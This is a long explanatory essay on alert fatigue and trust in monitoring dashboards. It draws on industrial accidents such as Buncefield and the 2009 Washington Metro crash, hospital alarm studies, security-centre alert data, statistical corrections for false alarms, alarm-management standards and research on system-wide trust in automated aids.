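# Alert fatigue and trust in monitoring dashboards: why more green indicators can mean less confidence in each

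## What an indicator reports, and what it means to trust it

A monitoring dashboard shows the state of a system through many indicators, each tied to one condition. An indicator is green when its condition is normal and red when it is not. People use these dashboards in refinery and railway control rooms, hospital wards and aircraft cockpits, and to keep websites running. On most days nearly every indicator is green, and they do other work until one turns red.

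Suppose a team running an online shop starts with ten status lights, including one for the database and one for the payment service. After every outage, someone adds a light for whatever broke, and within a few years the panel has 200. The database light is still green. Should the team trust it more or less than when it was one of ten?

Operators may trust a light less after its panel grows to 200 lights, even if its sensor and limit stay the same. They have watched the other 190 lights turn red, often for no good reason, and they have less time for each one. The light may also have become less reliable without anyone noticing, if the larger panel gets less maintenance per light or if all 200 now depend on one data feed. How much operators trust an indicator is separate from how much trust it deserves, and the two can move in opposite directions.

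### From the condition to the light

An indicator light depends on four parts, any of which can fail. A sensor turns the condition into a reading, a data path carries the reading to a computer, a rule (usually a threshold) compares it with a limit, and a display shows the result.

The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the explosion at a Hertfordshire oil depot in December 2005, describes such a chain failing at its first step, the gauge. Petrol was flowing into a tank that could hold six million litres. An automatic gauge sent the level to a screen in the control room, where three alarms were set to sound if the reading reached the "user", "high" or "high-high" level. At 3.05 in the morning the reading stopped rising although the tank went on filling. Everything after the gauge still worked, but the reading no longer matched the petrol level and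 stayed below all three limits, so none of the alarms could sound. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. A separate switch at a higher level, which should have shut the valves, also failed, and the vapour exploded soon after six.

The data path can break while every sensor still works. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a monitoring service called CloudWatch, and AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* explains what an alarm does when readings stop arriving. By default, an alarm with no readings left to evaluate moves to a state called INSUFFICIENT_DATA. The customer can choose instead to have the alarm keep its last state, or to count missing readings as good, in which case an alarm whose recent readings are all missing shows OK. Counting them as good suits metrics that produce data only when an error occurs, but the OK looks the same whether the service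 is healthy or the connection has been cut. One type of alarm watches many data series through a single query. If one of those series disappears, it goes to OK whatever the customer chose, with a note in a text field that no data came back.

Thresholds fail less dramatically. Somebody chose the limit, perhaps years ago, and the system has changed since. A disk light that turns red at 95 per cent full gives a day's warning on one machine and ten minutes' on another.

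The display and the person are at the far end of the chain. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an interview study of intensive-care nurses, one nurse recalled a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm, and nobody noticed the drop in time. The staff resuscitated the patient, but the recovery was poorer than they had hoped.

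Even when every part of the chain works, the label on a light names the condition people care about, while the sensor measures something easier. A light marked "payments" may show only that the payment server responds when another machine contacts it, which it can do while declining every card.

### Two error rates

An indicator is a test, in the same sense as a medical test, and it can be wrong in two ways.

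| | Condition abnormal | Condition normal |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicator red** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **Indicator green** | False green | Correct green |

A false alarm is a red light when the condition is normal. A false green is a green light when the condition is abnormal or has not been measured. An unmeasured condition may happen to be fine, but the light would have been green either way.

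The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases in which the indicator turns red, and the false green rate is the share of abnormal cases in which it stays green. A team can't infer one rate from the other, so an indicator that never raises a false alarm may still show green during faults. For example, an indicator wired permanently to green has a false alarm rate of zero but misses every fault.

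The Washington Metro had names for both errors. Its track circuits detect whether a train is on a given stretch of rail. A circuit that indicates a train where there is none is an "always-reporting block", and it delays trains. One that indicates empty track under a train is a "non-reporting block", and it can let another train run into the undetected one. Both terms appear in the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the federal accident investigators' report on a June 2009 crash in which a train ran into the back of a stopped one, killing nine people.

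Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by moving the alert threshold, but this increases the other kind. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, built an alert with this trade-off. Student pilots kept a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while a small traffic display in the corner of the screen warned them of aircraft on course to pass too close. Each run had 80 aircraft, 46 of them real conflicts. The alert had a high threshold in one experiment and a low one in the other, but its ability to tell conflicts from harmless aircraft was about the same in both. The last two rows below are calculated by dividing their counts.

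| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that set off the alert | 36 of 46 (78%) | 42 of 46 (91%) |
| Harmless aircraft that set it off | 10 of 34 (29%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Alerts that were correct | 36 of 46 (78%) | 42 of 58 (72%) |
| Silences that were correct | 24 of 34 (71%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |

The first two rows describe the instrument, but a pilot needs the last two, because a pilot sees only the alert or its absence and has to infer whether the aircraft is in conflict. Lowering the threshold made an alert less believable and its absence more believable, so the light's red and green deserve different amounts of trust. The last two rows also depend on how common trouble is. More than half of the aircraft in this experiment were conflicts, whereas abnormal conditions are rare on an ordinary dashboard.

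### Compliance and reliance

If red and green deserve different amounts of belief, people may also respond to them differently. Researchers still call the two responses compliance and reliance, the names given by the engineer Joachim Meyer. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students judged visual signals in a simulated production plant with the help of a two-state warning. The results suggested that compliance and reliance may be two dimensions of trust in a warning system. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) built a general analysis on the distinction.

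Compliance means acting when the indicator shows red, and reliance means not making one's own checks while it shows green. *Conceptual issues* gives the example of a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. The pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the light comes on, and relies on the light by giving the carburettor no thought while it is off, which is nearly the whole flight.

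Reliance is the reason for having a panel. People install a tank gauge, for example, so that they don't have to keep climbing the tank to look. Reliance is much harder to observe than compliance, because a response to an alert is time-stamped but there is no record of a check that nobody made. A team that judges its dashboard by how fast people answer alerts is measuring compliance and may know very little about reliance.

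People can trust an indicator's alerts less while trusting its silence more. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, pilots complied less with the version that gave more false alerts, yet they performed better on the flying task. Wickens and Colcombe reasoned that when an alert seldom misses a conflict, a pilot can ignore the traffic display while the alert is silent and attend to flying. They concluded that some increase in false alarms can be worthwhile, since systems that miss conflicts appear harmful. That is a fair conclusion for a laboratory task with one alert, but it is much weaker support for adding an indicator prone to false alarms to a panel that already has 199 others.

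Compliance and reliance are also not independent of each other. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) gave participants eight gauges, each with an automated aid, and made one aid unreliable. That aid's false alarms reduced both compliance with and reliance on the seven perfect aids, and did so more than its misses. This is an example of system-wide trust, in which people judge several indicators as one unit.

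Alert fatigue is mainly a failure of compliance, in which people respond to alerts more slowly, more weakly or not at all after exposure to many that needed no action. Most of the research comes from hospitals, where it is called alarm fatigue and has no agreed definition. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many defined it loosely or not at all. They also counted 27 ways of measuring it, more than half of them questionnaires. Their working definition adds sensory overload and emotional strain to the reduced response. Those matter for nurses' health, but the reduced response is the part that also applies to a control room or a software team.

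"Needed no action" is a broader category than "false". An alarm can accurately report a reading that everyone on the ward already knows about, and Michels and colleagues note that too many true alarms can also cause fatigue. The term "alarm fatigue" also covers two different things. One nurse in the interview study said that her threshold for alarms rises with long exposure, which is a dulling of attention. Another said that if a patient had been in for several days and the same alarm kept sounding, she would silence it without checking. She is judging how useful the alarm is, and she may often be right. More accurate alarms should lead the second nurse to start checking again. It is less clear that they would help the first nurse much if there were still just as many of them.

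People sometimes comply too much. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students adjusted only partly to how good the warning was and kept responding to worthless warnings until the end.

### Trust given and trust deserved

Trust is an attitude, and it is only one cause of compliance and reliance, which are behaviors. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust roughly as the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. An operator can trust an automatic system and still leave it off because switching it on takes time he does not have. An overworked operator may also rely on a gauge he does not much trust if he has nothing better.

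Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can actually do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. What an indicator can actually do depends on its two error rates and how often the condition goes wrong. People's trust in it comes largely from their experience, which is an incomplete guide to what it can do.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tracked that process. In each of 40 trials, 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, gave a final answer and then rated their trust. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by more than a right one raised it. The drop was larger when the final answer was also wrong, although the aid's mistake was no worse in those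 trials, so people judged the aid partly by the outcome. Participants learned after every trial whether their answer was correct. Dashboard owners mostly don't get this feedback. They usually discover a false alarm when somebody investigates it, but they may never discover a false green, in which case it doesn't lower their trust in the indicator.

Buncefield is a case of over-reliance. The tank gauge had stuck intermittently since a service in August 2005, and according to the COMAH Competent Authority neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors responded effectively. Its reading deserved little belief, but the control room worked to the alarms, so a supervisor with no alarm had no prompt to look further. The staff probably also trusted the gauge too much, but this is less certain. They were under growing pressure and had little control over the flow from two of the three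 pipelines that fed the site, which could also explain why they relied on it.

The Washington Metro is a better example of trust that was too low. IEEE Spectrum's *US safety board determines DC metro crash was failure* reports about 5,000 false track-occupied alarms and 3,000 false vacant-track alarms a week before the 2009 collision. Tyson (2010) reported in the Washington Post that problems in the track circuits were triggering the alarms and that staff in the operations centre were not acknowledging them. An investigator told her that people ignored the alarms because there were so many. This was an understandable judgement about the average alarm, but the alarms were evidence about the circuits themselves, and a circuit that cannot detect a train is a very different problem from one that reports a train that isn't there. The staff's trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity, the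 degree to which trust attaches to a particular component instead of the whole system, which would have been hard for anyone to maintain with about 8,000 alarms a week.

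## How false alarms accumulate and teach people to ignore alerts

The Washington Metro had thousands of alarms a week because its track circuits were faulty. Healthy instruments can also produce a steady supply of false alarms if there are enough of them. If each light in the online shop example has a 1 per cent chance of turning red on a day when its condition is normal, one light would raise three or four false alarms a year, which most teams would accept.

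### How a small error rate adds up

Write *a* for the chance that one indicator gives a false alarm on a given day. The chance that it stays green is 1 − *a*. If the indicators err independently of each other, the chance that all *n* of them stay green is (1 − *a*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one false alarm somewhere on the panel is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

With *a* at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is about 10 per cent for 10 indicators and 87 per cent for 200. The team that used to see a false alarm about every ten days now sees an average of two a day, although no individual indicator has become less reliable.

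*Nurses' reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit* (Bitan, Meyer and colleagues, 2004) applied the same formula to a ward in Beer Sheva, Israel. Each baby's monitor sounded an alarm 6.94 per cent of the time. A nurse looking after three babies would therefore hear at least one alarm about 19 per cent of the time, and with all six stations in the area occupied, this rose to 35 per cent. A nurse who answered every alarm could hardly have done anything else that took more than a few seconds.

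The formula holds only if errors are independent, and on a real dashboard they often aren't. A brief network fault may turn 50 lights red at once. The average number of false alarms stays at *n* × *a*, or two a day for the shop, but they fall on fewer days. In the extreme case, where all 200 lights always err together, the panel has false alarms on only 1 per cent of days, but has 200 of them each time.

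### What an alert is worth on a larger panel

Now add some real faults. Suppose the whole shop has one real fault per 100 days, and the panel always detects it. Over 1,000 days the team would see roughly this:

| | 10 indicators | 200 indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a real fault | 10 | 10 |
| Days with false alarms only | 95 | 857 |
| Share of alarm days with a real fault | 9.5% | 1.2% |

On the small panel, a red light is about ten times as likely on a day with a fault as on a day without one (100 per cent against 10), so it is good evidence of a fault. On the large panel it is only 1.15 times as likely (100 against 87), so someone who hears that "something is red" has learned almost nothing. The drop is even steeper if individual red lights are counted, because the large panel often has several false alarms on the same day. About 9 per cent of red lights are real on the small panel,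 compared with about half a per cent on the large one.

This calculation assumes that the 190 extra lights never find a fault the first ten would have missed. That can happen, for instance when a team adds five more lights for a database that already had one. But the shop's team added a light after each outage, so each one presumably monitors something new. Suppose instead that every light monitors its own condition, which goes wrong once in 1,000 days, the same rate as for each of the first ten. Each light then gives one true alarm for every ten false ones, so a red light signals a real fault about 9 per cent of the time on either panel. The share of alarm days with a real fault rises from 9.5 per cent to about 20, because a day with several red lights is more likely to include a real one.

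The team with 200 useful lights still has more work, because it sees about 2.2 red lights a day instead of one every nine days. This creates a staffing problem, but each alert is as believable as before. Most real panels probably fall between the two cases, because people tend to add lights for common faults first. If a later light covered a condition that arises once in 10,000 days and had the same 1 per cent false alarm rate, only about one in a hundred of its alerts would be real.

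Better sensors offer limited help when faults are this rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that even with a very sensitive detector and a very strict threshold, only a small proportion of warnings may be true. If the light for the once-in-10,000-days condition gave a false alarm only once in 1,000 days, ten of every eleven alarms would still be false.

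Distrust spreads from one indicator to another when a team remembers only that most red lights are false alarms, instead of keeping a separate tally for each light. The team then discounts the database light's alarms too, even though they are as reliable as ever.

### How people learn to discount alerts

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how people lose belief in warnings after a false alarm. He told volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time, which Breznitz called the false alarm effect. The experiments partly support the fable of the boy who cried wolf, but they measured fear rather than what people did about the threat, and a warning of an electric shock is very different from a tile on a dashboard.

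Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, varied the share of alarms that were true and counted how many alarms participants answered. About 90 per cent of participants matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms. For example, a person who does this answers about three in four alarms when three in four are true. The other 10 per cent of participants answered all the alarms or none.

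Matching the share of alarms checked to the share that are real is a poor policy when the alarms all look alike, although it feels reasonable. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *C* the cost of checking it and *L* the loss from ignoring a real one. Checking is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If one alarm in ten is real, the team should check every alarm when a missed fault costs 100 times as much as a check, but should check none and switch the alarm off when it costs only five times as much. A team that matches in the first case checks one alarm in ten, chosen more or less at random, and misses nine real faults out of ten.

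As the panel grows, the share of alarm days that are real falls from 9.5 per cent to 1.2 per cent. A team that matches its rate of investigation to that share would go from looking into about one alarm day in ten to about one in 87. I would not take this as a forecast for an actual team, which usually has some idea which alarms are serious.

 

The experiments also leave out most of the clues people use to tell alarms apart. But the arithmetic of matching still applies to anything that repeatedly interrupts a person for a decision, including approval requests from AI agents.

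False alarms can also weaken trust in green lights. Students in one study tracked a target while monitoring a simulated system with an automated aid prone to either false alarms or misses (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*). False alarms reduced both compliance (responding when the aid gives an alert) and reliance (trusting that all is well when it doesn't), while misses reduced only reliance. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did.

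By Meyer's analysis, this shouldn't happen. Compliance ought to depend on how often a red light is right, and reliance on how often a green one is, and an extra false alarm gives no reason to doubt a green light. People may be judging the aid's general quality, and assuming that a device that is wrong so often is unreliable in everything it does. Or false alarms may be easier to notice than misses. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Wickens and Colcombe's, although the extra false alerts in their experiments came with fewer missed conflicts.

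### Nurses on video

Laboratory participants have little to lose by ignoring an alarm. Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and his colleagues put cameras in patients' rooms to find out whether nurses with real patients behave the same way.

In the first study, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours, with half the sessions in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. They recorded 5,070 alarms. Research assistants and physicians then watched the video and judged whether each alarm for a clinical condition was valid and whether it was actionable. A valid alarm correctly reported the child's state. An actionable alarm was valid and also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation.

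In intensive care, 76 per cent of these alarms were valid, but only 13 per cent were actionable. On the ward, 39 per cent were valid and 1 per cent were actionable. Most of the intensive care alarms were therefore accurate but required no action, so the false-alarm formula covers only part of what those nurses were hearing.

Next the researchers looked at the 647 alarms that might have been serious and sounded while no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window or door, and compared this with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours. The table gives the minutes that passed before nurses had responded to half of these alarms, and to nine-tenths.

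| Nonactionable alarms in previous 2 hours | Intensive care: half | Intensive care: nine-tenths | Ward: half | Ward: nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower in the top group than in the bottom group. On the ward, the median response time was shortest in the top group, and the slowing appeared only among the slower responses. A statistical model fitted to all the response times still showed a clear difference between the bottom group and each of the others in both settings, but not between the middle and top groups.

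Bonafide and colleagues give several good reasons to be careful with this result. The sample was too small to adjust for the nurse's workload or the child's illness. A child whose monitor goes off 80 times in two hours differs in many ways from one whose monitor is quiet, and the top groups contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, perhaps from a handful of children. The nurses also knew about the cameras, although only four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of them.

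The study measured exposure by counting alarms per child, which matters even more for the fatigue explanation. A ward nurse typically had two to four patients, so she could have heard a hundred alarms from the other beds and still been in the lowest exposure group for this child. If fatigue were the cause, alarms from any bed should have dulled her attention. The study may instead have picked up a nurse's opinion of one child's monitor, which is closer to the matching that Bliss and colleagues found.

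The second study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2017, was large enough to adjust for some of these factors. It covered 551 hours of video, 38 nurses and 100 children, all on one medical unit. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, fewer than one in 200. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. This time, it did not vary with the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

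Other things did make a difference:

| | Median response (minutes) | Comparison (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm, against other alarms | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| Nurse with a single patient, against a heavier assignment | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| Nurse with under a year's experience, against a year or more | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Child on the complex care service, against other children | 5.3 | 11.1 |
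| Child with an earlier alarm that needed intervention, against none | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| No family in the room, against family present | 6.3 | 11.7 |

For ordinary wards, the second study deserves more weight than the first because it was larger and accounted for at least some of the differences between nurses and patients that could have produced the earlier result. It did not include intensive care, where the earlier effect was strongest, so that finding stands but has not been replicated. The second study's failure to find an effect also does not prove that there is none.

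### Dulled attention or good judgement

Bonafide interprets the 2017 results as showing that nurses were judging which alarms mattered, and doing it well. They reached the actionable ones in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. In the paper, which Healio quotes, he and his colleagues proposed that nurses use quick rules of thumb to estimate the chance that an alarm is life-threatening. The factors in the table resemble such rules. A child who has needed help before is more likely to need it again, and a parent at the bedside will call for help if something looks wrong.

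Nurses who were just worn down would be slow to answer every alarm, while nurses using judgement would be slow only when an alarm seemed harmless. Their quick response to lethal heart rhythms suggests judgement, but it isn't a very hard test, because alarms for serious events sound different, as Marjorie Funk, a nursing professor at Yale, told HealthDay (2017). The design of the sounds may therefore explain some of the nurses' apparent skill at recognising serious alarms.

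Bitan and colleagues found the same selectiveness years earlier in Beer Sheva. An observer pressed a button whenever a nurse treated the monitored baby, and a computer logged the alarms. In the minute after an alarm, nurses treated the baby about 10 per cent of the time, much the same as in any other minute, but about half the alarms lasted less than five seconds. After a longer alarm for low blood oxygen, the chance of treatment within a minute roughly doubled, to 20 per cent. After a longer alarm for breathing, it reached 40 per cent, though there were only eight of those.

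So the nurses were listening to the alarms and using them to decide which baby to see next. Bitan and colleagues even suggest that an alarm could be reassuring for some babies, since an infant sets it off by waving the arm with the sensor, and that sudden quiet might be the worrying sign.

Nurses give a similar account when asked for their reasons. Schondelmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, followed nine nurses who explained their decisions aloud as alarms went off. The nurses chose not to go in for 67 per cent of the alarms they heard from outside the room. They said that the alarm had been short, that they had just examined the child, or that a doctor or relative was already there. An editorial on the study, *Thinking Aloud* (2019), reports that the nurses heard 45 alarms from outside, made 15 visits, and afterwards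 judged five of those visits necessary. It also points out that a nurse who has to explain a decision may decide differently than she would on a busy shift. The nurses may also have thought of some of their reasons only after deciding.

False alarms can still do harm when staff use judgement in responding to them. HealthDay reports that slow responses endangered none of the 100 children in the 2017 study, but a sample that small is weak evidence about rare disasters. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Rules of thumb also fail predictably when a serious alarm looks like the trivial ones. A parent asleep in the chair can't monitor a child, and *Thinking Aloud* asks how families would feel if they knew staff were counting on them.

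The findings also don't rule out fatigue that builds up over years, which a two-hour window can't detect. Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as the rest. Long-term fatigue could explain this difference, but so could experience, if new nurses rush to alarms that experienced ones know can wait. Response times also grew a little longer with each hour of the shift, as they might in any tiring job.

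Workload is a third explanation, which often gets left out. Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found only two studies up to April 2015 that compared alarm exposure with response time. One was Bonafide's first study, and the other was by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues. In the Voepel-Lewis study, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients in the top quarter for alarms, against 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. The study found no link between response time and how many of the alarms had been false. If nurses responded more slowly to patients with more alarms, regardless of how many were false, the most likely reason is that they had too much to do.

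More recent figures from Sweden suggest that alarm volume has a modest effect, at least on how quickly staff confirm urgent alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, logged 396,011 alarms in three emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The high-severity time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, and the low-severity time rose by one second for about every five. The busier departments had 120 alarms an hour, so doubling that load would add about one second for urgent alarms and 25 for minor ones. Staff may confirm an alarm just by pressing a button, so these times don't show whether anyone went to the patient. They do suggest that people under pressure prioritize urgent alarms over minor ones, provided the system distinguishes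 between them.

### Security alerts

For computer dashboards, the best measurements come from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for intruders. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Limin Yang, Zhi Chen and colleagues analysed about 115 million network alerts that one centre had logged between 2018 and 2022, or close to 80,000 a day. The centre recorded 11 successful attacks in the same period.

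One attack can set off many alerts, and many of the other alerts concerned real attempts that failed, so dividing one number by the other would not give a false alarm rate. An alert about a failed break-in is true, but it may leave the analyst with nothing to do.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found the same difficulty with the word "false" when they surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The practitioners complained of very high false alarm rates, but their explanations showed that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", where the rule had correctly detected the behaviour but the behaviour was legitimate. For example, an administrator scanning the company's own machines looks just like an intruder doing it. A more accurate sensor wouldn't help much, because the sensor is already right. Instead, the rule needs information about who is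 allowed to do what.

Both studies are better evidence than surveys by security vendors, which typically ask analysts whether they feel overwhelmed and then sell products to fix the problem. But neither study timed analysts as their load went up, the way Bonafide and colleagues timed nurses. The studies establish that the alerts are numerous and mostly need no action, but the number of real attacks analysts miss as a result can only be inferred.

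### Stricter limits and their price

The obvious remedy is to make each light harder to set off. Statisticians have the same problem when they run many tests at once. Their simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. If the shop will tolerate a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm anywhere on its panel each day, each of its 200 lights can have a daily false alarm rate of 0.05 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The correction keeps the overall chance within 10 per cent whether or not the lights' false alarms are independent.

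Raising the alert threshold to reduce false alarms also produces more false greens. Suppose each light watches one daily reading that varies around its normal value in a bell curve, and turns red when the reading is more than a set number of standard deviations above normal. A small fault raises the reading by three standard deviations and a large one by five.

| | 1% false alarm rate per light | 0.05% false alarm rate per light |
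|---|---|---|
| Limit, in standard deviations above normal | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Chance of a false alarm somewhere among 200 lights | 87% | 10% |
| Small faults missed | 25% | 61% |
| Large faults missed | 0.4% | 4% |

This tradeoff is worthwhile for the large fault but not for the small one, which the light now misses more often than it catches. A team that counts only false alarms will still think the light has improved. The correction is also the same for every light. A team would do better to divide its allowance unevenly, with sensitive limits on the payment service and strict ones on things that can wait until Monday.

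Benjamini and Hochberg published a less strict correction in 1995. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The method ranks the readings from most to least surprising. To keep the false share to 10 per cent, it compares the most surprising reading with a limit of 10 per cent divided by 200, the second with twice that limit, the third with three times, and so on. It then flags every reading down to the last one that passes. During a big incident, when dozens of conditions are abnormal at once, this catches much more than Bonferroni does. But the shop mostly has single faults, and when one occurs on an otherwise quiet day, the method is about as strict as Bonferroni.

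Both methods depend on knowing how often a healthy reading would cross the limit, and for many dashboard lights nobody has worked that out. It is also easy to forget how often a computer checks the readings. If a limit has a 1 per cent false alarm rate per reading and is checked every minute, one light gives about 14 false alarms a day.

### Waiting before sounding the alarm

Delaying an alarm often has fewer drawbacks than setting a stricter limit. If the light turns red only when the condition lasts, blips don't trigger it and lasting faults still do, a little later. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, 87 per cent of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those. The nurses in Beer Sheva were already doing something similar when they disregarded the short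 alarms, and an automatic delay could have spared them the noise.

How long a team can delay an alert depends on how fast the condition does harm. A 30-second delay makes no practical difference when a disk takes a week to fill. Paine and colleagues describe a reanalysis of trial data in which a 15-second delay on blood oxygen alarms would have removed about as many alarms as lowering the limit by a large amount, but would also have delayed alarms for sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

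### Reviewing alarms one by one

Refineries and chemical plants have gone furthest in treating alarms as something to design. Three documents guide them: the American standard ISA-18.2 (revised 2016), its international counterpart IEC 62682 (second edition 2022) and the British industry guide EEMUA 191 (fourth edition 2024). All three are based on the idea that an alarm exists to make an operator do something. For each alarm, a review team records what could cause it, what will happen if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how much time there is. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal can stay on a screen or in a log, but it should no longer be an alarm.

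That addresses a problem no threshold can fix. The accurate but useless alarms in Philadelphia's intensive care unit and the benign triggers in security centres would both fail such a review. The standards also provide for "shelving", in which an operator silences a nuisance alarm for a limited time and the system records it.

The guidance includes load targets, the familiar one being an average of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator. The shop's 200 lights, with two false alarms a day, would easily meet that target, even if barely 1 per cent of alarm days involved a real fault. A load target keeps operators from being overloaded, but it doesn't measure whether an alarm is worth believing, and a plant can meet it by deleting alarms it needs. The valuable part of the guidance is the review itself, which is slow, expensive and easy to neglect once the alarm count looks acceptable.

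### Whether fewer alarms helped patients

Hospitals have tried many of these remedies, and nearly all have reduced the number of alarms, but there is little evidence that patients did better. Paine and colleagues found eight studies of such attempts, each in a single hospital. Only two were proper experiments, and most of the others changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change caused the results.

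In a randomised trial in a recovery unit for surgical patients, lowering the blood oxygen alarm limit from 90 to 85 per cent reduced alarms by 61 per cent but significantly increased episodes of truly low oxygen. The alarm count alone would have made the change look like a success. Some of the seemingly unnecessary alarms had probably been preventing these episodes by bringing a nurse while the patient was still at 88 or 89 per cent.

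Other results are more encouraging. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarises work by Pater and colleagues at a children's hospital, where alarm notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Nurses were more satisfied, and emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care stayed the same. Philips sells patient monitors and so has an interest in reporting success, but the claim is modest, since the work showed a reduction in notifications without measurable harm and did not show that patients benefited.

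Training can change how people respond to alarms without removing any. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses received a manual on handling alarms, and the share of alarms they dealt with effectively rose from 38.9 to 46.9 per cent, though they still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half.

One hospital in Paine and colleagues' review did report better outcomes while adding monitors. It put every patient in a high-risk group on continuous monitoring, with wide alarm limits and built-in delays, and had about four alarms per patient per day. Rescues and transfers to intensive care fell. The extra monitoring may explain most of the improvement, and the study did not report how many alarms there had been before. Even so, the hospital had many more monitors than before, and each produced few enough alarms for nurses to go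 and check.

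## How one unreliable indicator lowers trust in the others

Suppose the online shop's disk light raises a false alarm every week, while its database light hasn't raised one in a year. In many experiments with a similar mix of reliable and unreliable indicators, people come to doubt the reliable ones too.

### Two ways to judge a panel

System-wide trust is the hypothesis that people judge several indicators as one unit. The rival hypothesis, component-specific trust, is that a person's trust in an indicator depends only on that indicator's own record.

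The hypotheses make different predictions about how people treat a perfect indicator when its neighbour is unreliable. If trust is component-specific, people should treat the perfect indicator just as they would if its neighbour were perfect too. If trust is system-wide, they should follow its alerts less often, check more often while it is green, or give it a lower rating.

Many people probably fall somewhere between the two. A simple way to describe this is to let *w* stand for the weight a person gives to the panel's average record when judging one indicator:

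trust in an indicator = (1 − *w*) × its own record + *w* × the panel's average record

If one aid is right 70 per cent of the time and another is always right, their average accuracy is 85 per cent. Trust in the perfect aid is 100 per cent when *w* is 0, 92.5 per cent when *w* is one half, and 85 per cent when *w* is 1, at which point the person trusts both aids equally. Nobody does this sum in their head, but *w* can describe how far distrust has spread.

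### From two gauges to eight

The earliest experiments suggested that people trust each component separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes two studies from the 1990s in which Lee and Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Its three subsystems could run automatically or by hand, and one occasionally failed. People's trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others.

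Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found that participants seemed to combine their experience of two automated aids into a single estimate for the whole system. The 36 participants kept a cursor on a moving target, as a stand-in for flying a drone, while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), the aids were 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable, depending on the condition, and participants could agree with an aid or ignore it.

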